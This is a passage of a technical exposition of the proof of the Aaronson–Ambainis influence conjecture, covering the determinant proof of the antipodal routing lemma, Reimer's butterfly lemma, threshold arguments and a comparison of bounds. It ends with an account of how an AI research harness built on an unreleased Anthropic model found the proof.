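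The influence of i within a subcube can differ from its influence on the whole cube. But for any fixed choice of which bits vary, the subcubes split the whole cube into equal parts. If i is one of the varying bits, each pair of inputs that differ only at position i lies in exactly one part, so the influences within the parts average to Infᵢ[f]. The probability of a difference is therefore at most ½ · ½ · Infᵢ[f] = Infᵢ[f]/4, as the routing lemma requires.

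PSI notes that this reduction to subcubes is older than the proof. David Reimer used it to prove the van den Berg–Kesten conjecture, an inequality about random events that occur for separate reasons. Kahn, Saks and Smyth later used it for a related inequality, and their proof also compares certificates at opposite corners of a subcube.

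## How do determinants supply the key step of the proof?

The antipodal routing lemma matches each yes-input with a yes-input near its opposite corner. PSI's proof gets this matching from the determinant of a large matrix. Each way of matching the yes-inputs with each other contributes one term to the determinant, and the exponents in that term count the positions where the matched inputs differ from the opposite corners.

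### The exact statement

Let A now be the set of yes-inputs of a function f on n bits, rather than an average as in the previous section. Ideally, we would send every x in A to its opposite corner x̄, but x̄ may be a no-input. We now state the lemma with counts instead of the previous section's probabilities.

> For every x in A, let T(x) be a monochromatic face of x. Then there is a permutation π of A such that:
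>
> (a) for every x in A, π(x) differs from x at every position in T(x);
>
> (b) for every position i, at most Eᵢ inputs x in A have the same ith bit as π(x), where Eᵢ is the number of x in A for which xⁱ is not in A.

A permutation of A sends each member of A to a member of A, and no two to the same one. We say that π makes an error at position i if π(x) has the same ith bit as x, because π(x) then differs from x̄ there. Condition (b) is the bound that the routing lemma requires. The influence of variable i counts both inputs in every pair x, xⁱ with different answers, while Eᵢ counts only the yes-input, so Eᵢ/2ⁿ is half the influence.

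If A contains all 2ⁿ inputs, for example, every Eᵢ is 0 and π has to send each x to x̄.

The proof is easier to follow with a smaller set, A = {00, 01, 10}. Flipping the first bit takes only 01 out of A, and flipping the second bit takes only 10 out of A, so E₁ = E₂ = 1. At 00, {1} and {2} are both monochromatic faces, but {1, 2} isn't, because 11 is a no-input.

### Flipping the bits in order

Without the faces, the lemma has a short proof, which Blanc and colleagues include in their exposition. The proof starts at x and goes through the positions from 1 to n, flipping each bit unless the flip would lead out of A. Let π(x) be the final input.

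Step i swaps every pair of yes-inputs that differ only at position i and leaves the other yes-inputs in place. Each step therefore permutes A, so π does too, and exactly one walk is at each member of A just before step i. A walk at input w skips the flip if wⁱ is not in A, so exactly Eᵢ walks skip it. No other step changes bit i, so π makes exactly Eᵢ errors at position i.

For A = {00, 01, 10}, the walk from 00 flips the first bit and then has to skip the second, so it ends at 10. The walk from 01 ends at 00, and the walk from 10 ends at 01. There is one error at each position.

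This permutation satisfies condition (a) if T(00) = {1}, but not if T(00) = {2}. Going through the positions in the opposite order would fix this case, but in general different inputs can need different orders. One example is the set of six three-bit strings that don't start with 11, with T(000) = {1} and T(001) = {2}. From either of these inputs, flipping one of the first two bits blocks flipping the other. Position 1 must therefore come before position 2 for the face at 000, and after it for the face at 001.

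One could also try to start with a permutation that satisfies (b) and repair it to satisfy (a), without adding errors at any position. Blanc and colleagues note that this is impossible for some permutations, even with only three bits. For example, let

A = {000, 001, 011, 111},

for which every Eᵢ is 2. Swapping 000 with 111 and 001 with 011 makes two errors at position 1, none at position 2 and two at position 3. This satisfies (b). Now let T(001) = {3}. The only member of A that ends in 0 is 000, so any permutation that satisfies (a) must send 001 to 000. That is an error at position 2, where the original permutation had none.

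### A matrix that counts errors

The proof avoids this problem by combining all the permutations of A, half of them with a minus sign, so that some cancel. If a pattern of errors survives the cancellation, some permutation satisfies (a) and makes no more errors at any position than the pattern has there.

The determinant does this bookkeeping. Let M be a matrix with one row and one column for each member of A. Its determinant is a signed sum over all permutations π of A. The term for π is the product of the entries M[x, π(x)] over all x in A, with a plus sign if π can be produced by an even number of swaps and a minus sign if it takes an odd number.

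The entries of M contain formal variables ζ₁, …, ζₙ, which are symbols without values. The entry M[x, z] is the product of the ζᵢ over all positions i where x and z agree. If they agree nowhere, it is 1. For A = {00, 01, 10}, the matrix is:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | ζ₁ζ₂ | ζ₁ | ζ₂ |
| **01** | ζ₁ | ζ₁ζ₂ | 1 |
| **10** | ζ₂ | 1 | ζ₁ζ₂ |

In the product for a permutation π, the variable ζᵢ appears once for every x whose ith bit π keeps. Its exponent is therefore the number of errors that π makes at position i. With three yes-inputs there are six permutations:

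| Permutation | Contribution to det M |
|---|---|
| everything stays in place | +ζ₁³ζ₂³ |
| 00 and 01 swap | −ζ₁³ζ₂ |
| 00 and 10 swap | −ζ₁ζ₂³ |
| 01 and 10 swap | −ζ₁ζ₂ |
| 00 → 01 → 10 → 00 | +ζ₁ζ₂ |
| 00 → 10 → 01 → 00 | +ζ₁ζ₂ |

The last three permutations all make one error at each position. One of them has a minus sign, so a single ζ₁ζ₂ remains, and the sum is

det M = ζ₁ζ₂(1 − ζ₁²)(1 − ζ₂²).

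In the example with {000, 001, 011, 111}, the permutation that we could not repair cancels completely. Exactly four permutations of that set make no error at position 2. All four contribute ζ₁²ζ₃², two with a plus sign and two with a minus sign. The determinant is

−ζ₁²ζ₂²ζ₃²(1 − ζ₁²)(1 − ζ₂²)(1 − ζ₃²),

and every term in it has an exponent of at least 2 for each variable.

To include the faces, let M_T be the matrix M with the entry for x and z replaced by 0 whenever x and z agree at some position in T(x). If π violates (a), its product in det M_T contains a 0, so only the permutations that satisfy (a) contribute to the determinant.

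So it is enough to find a monomial (a product of powers of the ζᵢ) that has a nonzero coefficient in det M_T and whose exponent in each ζᵢ is at most Eᵢ. At least one permutation must contribute this monomial. That permutation satisfies (a) because it contributes to det M_T, and it satisfies (b) because its error counts are the monomial's exponents.

### Rows of M_T from rows of M

Setting entries of a matrix to 0 usually changes its determinant unpredictably. Here the change can be controlled because each row of M_T, multiplied by a simple factor, is a combination of rows of M.

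Suppose first that T(x) contains a single position i. Then

(1 − ζᵢ²) · (row x of M_T) = (row x of M) − ζᵢ · (row xⁱ of M).

To check this in column z, note that x and xⁱ agree with z at the same positions apart from i, so those positions contribute the same factor to every term. That leaves two cases at position i:

- If x and z agree at i, the two rows of M contribute ζᵢ and 1, so the right side is ζᵢ − ζᵢ · 1 = 0. The entry of M_T is also 0.
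- If x and z differ at i, the rows contribute 1 and ζᵢ, so the right side is 1 − ζᵢ². The entry of M_T is the same as in M, so the left side has this factor too.

For a face with two positions i and j, we do the same at both, which gives row x, minus ζᵢ times row xⁱ, minus ζⱼ times row xʲ, plus ζᵢζⱼ times the row of x with both bits flipped. This combination equals (1 − ζᵢ²)(1 − ζⱼ²) times row x of M_T. In general, the combination uses the rows of all inputs reachable from x by flipping positions in T(x).

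All these inputs must be in A, since M has no rows for no-inputs. They are in A because T(x) is a monochromatic face. As PSI points out, the proof of the lemma doesn't use the fact that T(x) is monochromatic anywhere else.

We can write the identities for all the rows as one equation between matrices,

D · M_T = F · M.

Here D is a diagonal matrix that holds the factors 1 − ζᵢ², and F holds the coefficients of the combinations. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so

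det D · det M_T = det F · det M.

### The determinant equivalence lemma

If we set every ζᵢ to 0, the factors in D become 1, and the only nonzero coefficient left in each row x of F is the 1 for row x itself. Both matrices therefore become the identity matrix, which has determinant 1, so det D and det F are polynomials with constant term 1.

Call a monomial of a polynomial minimal if no other monomial in the polynomial divides it. In the determinant of the three-input example, ζ₁ζ₂ is the only minimal monomial. Multiplying any polynomial q by a polynomial u doesn't change the minimal monomials if u is 1 plus terms that each contain at least one variable. The product uq equals q plus further terms, each of which is a monomial of q times at least one extra variable, so none of them can cancel a minimal monomial of q or be minimal itself.

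So det M has the same minimal monomials as det F · det M, and det M_T has the same minimal monomials as det D · det M_T. These two products are equal, so det M and det M_T have the same minimal monomials, with the same coefficients, whatever faces we choose. Blanc and colleagues call this the determinant equivalence lemma. PSI's paper makes the same argument with the monomials of lowest total degree.

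### Bounding the exponents

It remains to show that the exponents in a minimal monomial are small enough, and for this we can use our freedom to choose the faces. Fix a position i. For every x in A, choose the face {i} if xⁱ is also in A, and the empty set otherwise. A permutation that satisfies (a) for these faces can have an error at i on input x only if xⁱ is not in A, and there are Eᵢ such inputs in A. So ζᵢ has exponent at most Eᵢ in every monomial of the determinant for these faces. By the equivalence lemma, the same is true of every minimal monomial of det M.

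We can repeat this for each position, with different faces each time. Since det M doesn't depend on the faces, all n bounds apply to the same minimal monomials.

Only the permutation that leaves everything in place produces an error at every position for every input. No other term can therefore cancel its term, so det M is not 0 and there is at least one minimal monomial.

For the faces T(x) in the lemma, any minimal monomial of det M also appears in det M_T, and its exponents are at most E₁, …, Eₙ. A permutation that contributes this monomial satisfies both (a) and (b), which completes the proof.

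PSI bounds the exponents differently. Suppose A contains eᵢ pairs of inputs that differ only at position i. Combining the two rows of each pair, as in the row identity, shows that det M is divisible by (1 − ζᵢ²) to the power eᵢ. The degree of det M in ζᵢ is at most the size of A, which is 2eᵢ + Eᵢ, so the remaining factor has degree at most Eᵢ in ζᵢ. Since 1 − ζᵢ² has constant term 1, the minimal monomials come from the remaining factor. In both examples above, these factors are visible in the determinant.

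Determinants that factor in this way were already known. PSI notes that M is closely related to a matrix that Alexander Varchenko studied in 1993. In his matrix, planes cut space into regions, each plane has a weight, and the entry for two regions is the product of the weights of the planes that separate them. Varchenko proved that the determinant is a product of factors of the form 1 − w², where w is a product of weights.

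### The three-input example with faces

For A = {00, 01, 10}, choose the faces T(00) = {1}, T(01) = {2} and T(10) = {1}. The matrix M_T is:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 0 | 0 | ζ₂ |
| **01** | ζ₁ | 0 | 1 |
| **10** | ζ₂ | 1 | 0 |

The first row follows from the row identity. Subtracting ζ₁ times row 10 of M from row 00 gives 0, 0 and ζ₂ − ζ₁²ζ₂, and dividing by 1 − ζ₁² leaves 0, 0 and ζ₂.

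Since that row has only one nonzero entry, 00 must go to 10. Then 01 can only go to 00, which leaves 01 for 10. Only one permutation survives, and

det M_T = ζ₁ζ₂.

This is the minimal monomial of det M. The surviving permutation has one error at position 2, because it sends 00 to 10 and keeps the second bit. It also has one error at position 1, because it sends 01 to 00 and keeps the first bit. Both counts equal the permitted maximum, E₁ = E₂ = 1.

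In this example, det D = (1 − ζ₁²)²(1 − ζ₂²) and det F = 1 − ζ₁², so both sides of det D · det M_T = det F · det M equal ζ₁ζ₂(1 − ζ₁²)²(1 − ζ₂²).

### The short proof without a permutation

Huffstutler and colleagues use the same matrix and the same row identity, but they never extract a permutation. They need only to limit how many yes-inputs x have a no-input at x̄ from which every permitted route back to A has length at least 1. (Each position i has a length ℓᵢ, as in the previous section.)

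They define the weight of a monomial as the sum of its exponents, each multiplied by the length of its position. A monomial of lowest degree in det M has weight at most ℓ₁E₁ + … + ℓₙEₙ. They then apply the row identity only to the rows of the inputs x they want to count. In these rows, a nonzero entry in column z corresponds to a permitted route from x̄ to z, so every monomial in that entry has weight at least 1.

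Every term of the new determinant uses one entry from each of these rows, so its weight is at least the number of inputs to be counted. Because the lowest-degree monomial is still present after the change, this number is at most ℓ₁E₁ + … + ℓₙEₙ.

### Reimer's butterfly lemma

Without (b), the claim that some permutation of A satisfies condition (a) is equivalent to the butterfly lemma, which David Reimer used in 1994 to prove the van den Berg–Kesten conjecture. The lemma is named after a picture of x and its face T, in which the butterfly's body is x with the bits in T flipped. One wing contains all inputs between x and the body, and the other contains all inputs between the body and x̄. Condition (a) requires π(x) to lie in the second wing.

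Blanc and colleagues compare the versions of the antipodal routing lemma:

| Conditions on the map from A to A | Proof |
|---|---|
| (a) | Flip the bits in T(x) |
| (b) | Flip the bits in order and skip flips that leave A |
| (a), and the map is a permutation | Reimer's butterfly lemma |
| (a) and (b) | Determinants with formal variables |

Reimer's lemma is usually stated as a count. For any family of butterflies that start at different inputs x, the number of inputs that lie in both a first wing and a second wing is at least the number of butterflies. PSI derives the permutation from this with Hall's theorem. Suppose each person in a set accepts certain partners. Hall's theorem guarantees that everyone can be matched with a different partner they accept, provided that the members of every group together accept at least as many partners as the group has members. Here each x accepts the yes-inputs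 in its second wing, and Reimer's lemma ensures that every group of x's accepts enough of them.

### The van den Berg–Kesten–Reimer inequality

Let X and Y be two events, given as sets of n-bit strings. They occur disjointly at x if x has a certificate for belonging to X and a certificate for belonging to Y that share no position. The inequality states that, for a random x,

Pr[X and Y occur disjointly] ≤ Pr[X] · Pr[Y].

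For example, let X and Y both be the event that at least one of two bits is 1. They occur disjointly only when both bits are 1, which has probability 1/4, and the product on the right is 9/16.

Van den Berg and Kesten proved the inequality in 1985 for increasing events, which are events that still hold after any 0 is changed to a 1, and conjectured it for all events. Their motivation was percolation, the study of random networks in which each link is open or closed. In their review of the inequality, Borgs, Chayes and Randall (1999) describe a decade of attempts before Reimer proved the general case. In one attempt, van den Berg and Fiebig extended the result to events that combine an increasing condition with a decreasing one.

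With the permutation from (a), the proof is short. Let A = X. If X and Y occur disjointly at x, choose disjoint certificates C for X and D for Y, and let T(x) be the set of all positions outside C. Flipping any of these positions keeps the input in X, so T(x) is a monochromatic face. For every other x in X, let T(x) be empty.

If X and Y occur disjointly at x, then π(x) is in X and differs from x at every position in D. The opposite corner of π(x) therefore agrees with x on D, so it belongs to Y. Since π sends different inputs to different places, the number of inputs where X and Y occur disjointly is at most the number of members of X whose opposite corner is in Y. According to *A BK inequality for randomly drawn subsets of fixed size* (2011), proving this bound was the crucial part of Reimer's paper, and other researchers had already found that it would imply the conjecture.

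To finish the proof, we apply the bound in every subcube and add up the results, as we did for the routing lemma. Each pair of a member of X and a member of Y counts once, and each input lies in 2ⁿ subcubes. So 2ⁿ times the number of inputs where the events occur disjointly is at most the size of X times the size of Y. Dividing by 4ⁿ gives the inequality.

### The dual inequality

*The Dual BKR Inequality and Rudich's Conjecture* (Kahn, Saks and Smyth, 2010) uses the butterfly lemma to prove an inequality about two independent random inputs x and y. The inequality bounds the probability that x is in X, y is in Y, and they have certificates that share no position where x and y differ. This probability is at most the probability that a single random input is in both X and Y.

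The proof is almost the same. At opposite corners x and x̄, we again let T(x) contain all positions outside the certificate for X. Then π(x) stays in X and agrees with x̄ on the certificate for Y, so it belongs to both X and Y. Summing over all subcubes gives the result for every pair x, y.

Smyth used the inequality to prove a conjecture of Steven Rudich about sets of terms, where a term is a condition that fixes some of the bits. Rudich conjectured that if nearly all inputs satisfy exactly one term in the set, then one of the terms shares variables with terms that together cover at least a fixed fraction of all inputs. Smyth also used the inequality to prove a conjecture of Gábor Tardos. Both conjectures came from questions about random oracles.

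If X contains the yes-inputs of a function and Y contains the no-inputs, no input belongs to both. The dual inequality then gives only the familiar fact that ordinary certificates for different answers overlap. That isn't enough for fractional certificates, which can overlap by a tiny positive amount. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof needs condition (b), the new part of the lemma, to measure how far the routes go.

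The proof of the lemma is also new. Reimer used linear algebra too, but with arithmetic modulo 2. He gave each input x a vector with 2ⁿ entries, built from one factor per position. Each factor depends on the bit at that position and on whether the position is in T(x). The butterfly lemma follows because the vectors are linearly independent. The determinant proof replaces these vectors with rows of polynomials, whose exponents count the errors.

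Neither approach constructs the permutation directly. The determinant proof only shows that the terms for a certain pattern of errors don't all cancel, so at least one suitable permutation exists. PSI lists a direct combinatorial construction as an open problem. For the routing lemma, π could be any map that satisfies (a) and (b), even one that isn't a permutation, but Blanc and colleagues know of no simpler proof for this weaker version.

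## How does the proof return to polynomials, and how strong is the bound?

The proof returns to polynomials by means of thresholds. For any number t, "is p(x) greater than t?" is a yes-or-no question, so the certificate-influence inequality guarantees an influential variable for its answer. It remains to show that some variable also has a large influence on p itself. Blanc and colleagues do this with a single random threshold, which gives an influence of order Var[p]⁸/d¹². PSI uses all thresholds at once and gets the stronger bound

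8√15/(125π⁴) · Var[p]^(5/2)/d⁶,

in which the constant is about 0.0025.

### Certificates for a threshold question

Let fₜ(x) be 1 if p(x) > t and 0 otherwise. Dividing the weights of a fractional certificate for p at x by |p(x) − t| gives a fractional certificate for fₜ at x, because p must change by at least |p(x) − t| before fₜ changes.

In the four-bit example, p = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃ is above 0.5 exactly when x₄ = 1, so f₀.₅ is x₄. At the input 1111, p is 0.9 and has a certificate of cost 1. Dividing by 0.4, the gap between p and the threshold, raises the cost to 2.5. At 0001, p is only 0.6, so the gap is 0.1 and a certificate of cost 0.8 becomes one of cost 8. Raising the threshold to 0.599 increases the cost at 0001 to 800, even though the function is still x₄ and a weight of 1 on that bit would be enough.

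The certificate-influence inequality tolerates such inputs because it averages the reciprocals of the costs. Suppose that p has a certificate of cost at most K at every input. Let a(t) be the average of p(x) − t over all inputs, where inputs with p(x) ≤ t count as 0, and let b(t) be the average of t − p(x), where inputs with p(x) > t count as 0. Then some variable has influence at least

4·a(t)·b(t)/K²

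on fₜ. In the example, K is 1. For t = 0.5, a is 0.1 and b is 0.15, so the guaranteed influence is 0.06. For t = 0.599 it is still 0.04, although one of the certificates now costs a hundred times as much. (The true influence of x₄ on the answer is 1 in both cases.)

A variable can have much more influence on fₜ than on p. If p is the average of 101 bits and t = 1/2, then fₜ is Majority, and each bit has influence 0.08 on fₜ but only about 0.0001 on p. The average is close to 1/2 on most inputs, so a tiny change in p is often enough to change fₜ.

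### A random threshold

Blanc and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing t at random. Let μ be the average of p, and let σ be the average of |p(x) − μ|. At t = μ, both a(t) and b(t) equal σ/2, because the deviations above and below the average balance. Moving t changes each by at most the distance moved. So for every t within σ/4 of μ, both are at least σ/4, and some variable has influence at least σ²/(4K²) on fₜ.

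Now suppose that flipping bit i takes p from above t to t or below. For any width θ > 0, there are two possibilities:

- p(x) was in the window between t and t + θ.
- p fell by more than θ. By Markov's inequality, flipping bit i changes p by more than θ on at most a fraction Infᵢ[p]/θ² of all inputs.

The influence of variable i on fₜ, counting flips in both directions, is at most twice the probability that p(x) is in the window, plus Infᵢ[p]/θ².

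For an unlucky t, the window can contain a large share of the inputs. But if we choose t uniformly from the interval between μ − σ/4 and μ + σ/4, which has length σ/2, any given p(x) is in the window with probability at most 2θ/σ. Let M be the largest influence on p. Averaging over t gives

σ²/(4K²) ≤ M/θ² + 4θ/σ.

A wide window makes the first term on the right small and the second large. The choice θ = (σM)^(1/3) balances them, and solving for M gives

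M ≥ σ⁸/(8000·K⁶).

Since |p(x) − μ| is at most 1, it is at least as large as its square, so σ ≥ Var[p]. Substituting Agarwal and Ben-David's bound, K = (π²/4)·d², gives an influence of order Var[p]⁸/d¹². This proves the conjecture, but the exponents are large because choosing θ leaves a cube root of M, and solving for M triples every other exponent. Blanc and colleagues chose not to optimise the exponents to keep the argument simple.

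### All thresholds at once

PSI doesn't choose a threshold at all. Its argument starts from the all-pairs inequality with a length ℓᵢ for each variable. For fₜ, we divide p's certificate at x by p(x) − t and its certificate at y by t − p(y). The inequality becomes

ℓ₁·Inf₁[fₜ] + … + ℓₙ·Infₙ[fₜ] ≥ 4 · the average of (p(x) − t)(t − p(y))/s(x, y),

where only pairs with p(y) < t < p(x) count. The weighted overlap s(x, y) comes from p's own certificates, so it does not depend on t.

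We now integrate both sides over t. The inputs x and xⁱ have different answers exactly when t lies between p(x) and p(xⁱ). The integral of Infᵢ[fₜ] is therefore the average of |p(x) − p(xⁱ)|, the absolute change in p when bit i flips. We call this average Lᵢ. A tiny change in p changes the answer for only a tiny range of thresholds, so it adds little to the integral and we no longer need a window.

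On the right, the integral of (p(x) − t)(t − p(y)) from p(y) to p(x) is (p(x) − p(y))³/6. The result is

ℓ₁L₁ + … + ℓₙLₙ ≥ (2/3) · the average of (p(x) − p(y))³/s(x, y),

where only pairs with p(y) < p(x) count.

The next step is to choose the lengths and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, much as in the proof of the certificate-influence inequality. If we keep only the pairs with p(y) ≤ r < p(x) for some number r, we get what PSI calls the third-moment inequality:

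(the average of (p(x) − r)³, counting inputs with p(x) ≤ r as 0) · Pr[p(x) ≤ r] ≤ (3/2)·K²·(the largest Lᵢ).

Let r be a median m of p, so that p(x) ≤ m for at least half of all inputs and p(x) ≥ m for at least half. Applying the inequality to both p and −p shows that the average of |p(x) − m|³ is at most 6K² times the largest Lᵢ. That average is also at least Var[p]^(3/2), so some variable has

Lᵢ ≥ Var[p]^(3/2)/(6K²).

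The mean of the squared changes is at least the square of the mean absolute change, so Infᵢ[p] ≥ Lᵢ². Infᵢ[p] is therefore at least Var[p]³/(36K⁴), which is of order Var[p]³/d⁸. This is already much better than the bound from a random threshold.

### Averaging over light variables

Lᵢ² is much smaller than the influence if a bit rarely matters but makes a big difference when it does. Suppose flipping a bit changes p by 1 on one input in a hundred and has no effect on the others. Its mean absolute change, Lᵢ, and its influence are then both 0.01, but Lᵢ² is 0.0001.

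PSI's last step avoids squaring by using the ratio Infᵢ[p]/Lᵢ, which is large when the changes that do occur are large. For p between 0 and 1, a variable is "light" if this ratio is below 1.6·Var[p]/L, where L is the sum of all the Lᵢ. The Lᵢ of the light variables add up to at most L, so their influences add up to at most 1.6·Var[p].

Let h be the polynomial we get by averaging p over all settings of the light variables. It has three useful properties:

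- It keeps at least 60% of the variance. Averaging over one variable lowers the variance by a quarter of that variable's influence at the time, and never raises the influence of any other variable.
- It has a certificate of cost at most K at every input, because we can average p's certificates in the same way.
- No mean absolute change is larger for h than for p, and those of the light variables are now 0.

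Applied to h, the previous bound gives a variable whose mean absolute change is at least (0.6·Var[p])^(3/2)/(6K²). This variable can't be light, so its influence on p is at least 1.6·Var[p]/L times its mean absolute change. Multiplying the two bounds gives

Infᵢ[p] ≥ (4√15/125) · Var[p]^(5/2)/(L·K²).

In the four-bit example, the mean absolute change is 0.5 for x₄ and 0.1 for each of the other three variables, so L = 0.8 and the cutoff is 0.145. The ratios are 0.5 for x₄, 0.2 for x₁ and x₂, and 0.1 for x₃, so only x₃ is below the cutoff and counts as light. Averaging over x₃ replaces it with 1/2, which leaves 0.15 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ and lowers the variance from 0.0725 to 0.07.

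### The final theorem

So far, PSI's argument works for any real-valued function of n bits. The degree enters only when we bound K and L. PSI's own proofs give K ≤ (π²/2)·d² and L ≤ 2d² for a bounded polynomial of degree d, and substituting these values gives the final theorem:

> Let p be a polynomial of degree at most d in n variables, with 0 ≤ p(x) ≤ 1 for every x in {0,1}ⁿ and Var[p] > 0. Then some variable i has
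>
> Infᵢ[p] ≥ 8√15/(125π⁴) · Var[p]^(5/2)/d⁶ ≥ (Var[p]/d)⁷.

The second inequality gives a weaker bound with a simpler formula. Since Var[p] is at most 1/4, Var[p]^(5/2)/d⁶ is at least 128·(Var[p]/d)⁶. Multiplying by the constant 0.0025 gives a lower bound of about 0.33·(Var[p]/d)⁶. This is larger than (Var[p]/d)⁷, which is at most 0.25·(Var[p]/d)⁶ because Var[p]/d is at most 1/4.

Better constants were already available. Agarwal and Ben-David's bound halves K, which multiplies the guaranteed influence by 4. The bound of Filmus and colleagues on single-bit changes halves L, which doubles the guaranteed influence. With both changes, the constant is about 0.02, large enough for the simpler formula to hold with exponent 6 instead of 7.

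For the four-bit example, the theorem guarantees an influence of about 5.6 · 10⁻⁸, while x₄ has influence 0.25. Much of this gap comes from the general bounds on K and L. For degree 2, they allow K to be almost 20 and L to be 8, but the example has K = 1 and L = 0.8. With the example's values, the guaranteed influence is about 0.0002.

### Where the exponents come from

The exponent 5/2 is the sum of 3/2 from the third-moment inequality and 1 from the cutoff for light variables. The exponent 6 is the sum of 4 from the factor K² and 2 from L.

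The two exponents are linked. Multiplying a function by a constant c multiplies its variance and influences by c², and K and L by c. A bound that holds for all real-valued functions must scale the same way on both sides, as Var^(5/2)/(L·K²) does, because c⁵/c³ = c². Since L is at most K, this bound also implies one of order Var^(5/2)/K³. A bound of the form Var^α/K^γ can hold for all functions only if γ = 2α − 2, so lowering the exponent of the variance by 1/2 removes one factor of K, and therefore two powers of the degree, from the denominator.

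### A bound from a classical algorithm

Huffstutler and colleagues also use a threshold, but they apply it to a question with a promise. They first extend the question to all inputs by defining a function g. For any string z and each yes-input that satisfies the promise, they add up the yes-input's weights at the positions where the two differ. The smallest of these sums, capped at 1, is g(z). It equals 0 at the promised yes-inputs and 1 at the promised no-inputs.

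Some threshold between 1/4 and 3/4 turns g into a yes-or-no function with low total influence and cheap certificates at every promised input. Their classical algorithm repeatedly reads the most influential bit of this function. If a quantum algorithm answers the original question with T queries and a fraction c of all strings satisfy the promise, the classical algorithm is right on all but a fraction α of those strings after a number of queries of order

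T⁶/(αc)².

PSI's influence bound leads to a number of order T⁷/(αc)^(7/2), so the short proof gives a cheaper simulation for yes-or-no questions.

Ashley Montanaro asked whether the argument also proves the conjecture for bounded polynomials, and Huffstutler and colleagues added an appendix showing that it does. Aaronson and Ambainis had used influential variables to build a classical algorithm, whereas the appendix uses a classical algorithm to show that an influential variable exists. For a bounded polynomial p of degree d and variance v, the algorithm decides whether p(x) is above its average, given the promise that p(x) differs from the average by at least v/4. At least a fraction 3v/4 of all inputs satisfy this promise. The algorithm makes D queries, where D is of order d⁶/v⁵, and the promised inputs it gets wrong make up at most a fraction v/16 of all inputs.

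If we write the algorithm's answers as −1 and 1, their covariance with p is at least 3v/8. By a version of the OSSS inequality, this covariance is at most D·√M/2, where M is the largest influence on p. Intuitively, the answers can't correlate strongly with p after only a few queries if no single bit has much effect on p. Together, the two bounds imply that M is at least of order v²/D², which is v¹²/d¹².

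The table compares the influence bounds, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Guaranteed influence | Effect of doubling the degree | Effect of halving the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random threshold (Blanc and colleagues) | Var⁸/d¹² | 4,096 times smaller | 256 times smaller |
| All thresholds, then squaring (PSI) | Var³/d⁸ | 256 times smaller | 8 times smaller |
| All thresholds, then averaging (PSI) | Var^(5/2)/d⁶ | 64 times smaller | 5.7 times smaller |
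| Classical algorithm (Huffstutler and colleagues) | Var¹²/d¹² | 4,096 times smaller | 4,096 times smaller |

### How much better could the bound be?

The exponent of the variance can't be less than 2, because for the average of n bits the largest influence is 16 times the square of the variance.

In this example, PSI's method gives a lower bound on influence that is too small by a factor of order √n. For 10,000 bits, each influence is 10⁻⁸, but the method guarantees only about 4 · 10⁻¹³, even with the smallest possible certificates. The loss occurs in the step from certificates to mean absolute changes. When t is near 1/2, fₜ resembles Majority, for which the certificate-influence inequality gives roughly the square of the true influence. Integrating over t doesn't recover the loss at each threshold.

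Majority shows that the bound must also depend on the degree, and a Chebyshev polynomial shows that the power of d must be at least 2. Let d be odd, let s be the average of d² bits, and let p = (1 + T_d(2s − 1))/2, where T_d is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree d. The value of 2s − 1 is typically about 1/d away from 0. In that range T_d behaves like a sine wave with period about 2π/d, so the variance of p stays near 0.11 as d grows. Flipping one bit moves 2s − 1 by 2/d² and changes p by at most about 1/d. Each influence is therefore at most about 1/d².

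PSI leaves the best exponents open, including whether the variance exponent can be 2. It also asks whether every function with certificates of cost at most K has a variable with influence at least a constant times Var²/K². If so, bounded polynomials would satisfy a bound of order Var²/d⁴. The certificate-influence inequality already proves the Var²/K² bound for yes-or-no functions, so the question remains open only for functions that take intermediate values. As of early December 2026, no improvement on the exponents 5/2 and 6 appears to have been published.

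## How did Physical Superintelligence's AI system find the proof?

PSI's system used instances of an unreleased Anthropic model to search the literature, propose inequalities and work out how to prove them. It had a complete proof by the third day of the run. David Turturean chose the problem and built the software around the model, and the AI produced the mathematical statements. PSI has not named the model or published what the run cost.

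### The people and the harness

Aaronson says that Turturean and Jim Halverson led PSI's work on the conjecture. Turturean is the paper's only author. He writes in its AI disclosure that he scoped the problem, developed a research harness and ran it on PSI's infrastructure. A harness is software that runs many instances of a language model, gives them tasks and passes messages between them. Halverson discussed the work with Turturean, audited the proof and commented on a draft. Phiala Shanahan commented on the Lean version.

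Inside the harness, some instances searched for existing ideas and others proposed new ones. Instances also combined and tested these ideas, and supervised other instances' work and communication. So the model did at least some of the work of directing the research, as well as the research itself.

PSI does not describe how the instances tested ideas. Many statements in the proof are easy to test on small cases, since there are only 256 yes-or-no functions of three bits. One tempting shortcut to the antipodal routing lemma, the combinatorial core of the proof, fails even at that size. Blanc and colleagues remark that any AI system can easily find the counterexamples.

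### Which model was it?

The paper and PSI's announcement refer only to "a non-public Anthropic model". Aaronson calls it an internal Claude model (Claude is Anthropic's family of language models). Neither PSI nor Aaronson says which version it is.

Claude Fable 5.2 is an obvious candidate. Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, three days after PSI's announcement, but had given some outsiders access earlier. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes using the model "quite a bit" before launch.

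In another case from the same week, a physics preprint dated 7 November attributed a calculation to an unspecified internal Claude research model. Anthropic later credited the calculation to Fable 5.2, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026).

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have made a similar identification for PSI's proof. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), opens with a list of what the model did in prerelease testing. The list includes solutions to two open problems in black hole physics and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 30 hours, but not a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The exposition by Blanc and colleagues, dated 10 November, still attributes the discovery to a non-public model, although Fable 5.2 had been public for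 a day.

Neither detail is strong evidence, because Anthropic's list is only a selection and Blanc and colleagues may have written their note before the launch. The model could have been an early version of Fable 5.2 or another model that Anthropic had not released.

### Working backwards from the goal

An appendix to the paper reconstructs the run. It gives the order in which the main statements first came up and in which the system first wrote down proofs of them, as best PSI could determine afterwards. It contains no dates or transcripts.

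At the start of the run, before the system proposed any of the main statements, some instances brought in David Reimer's inequality and butterfly lemma, and the dual inequality of Kahn, Saks and Smyth. These instances set the goal of finding a version of these older results for fractional certificates.

For yes-or-no functions, the dual inequality gives nothing new about ordinary certificates, but its fractional counterpart led to the proof. Lovett and Zhang had instead modelled their conjectured inequality on Talagrand's, but their conjecture was false.

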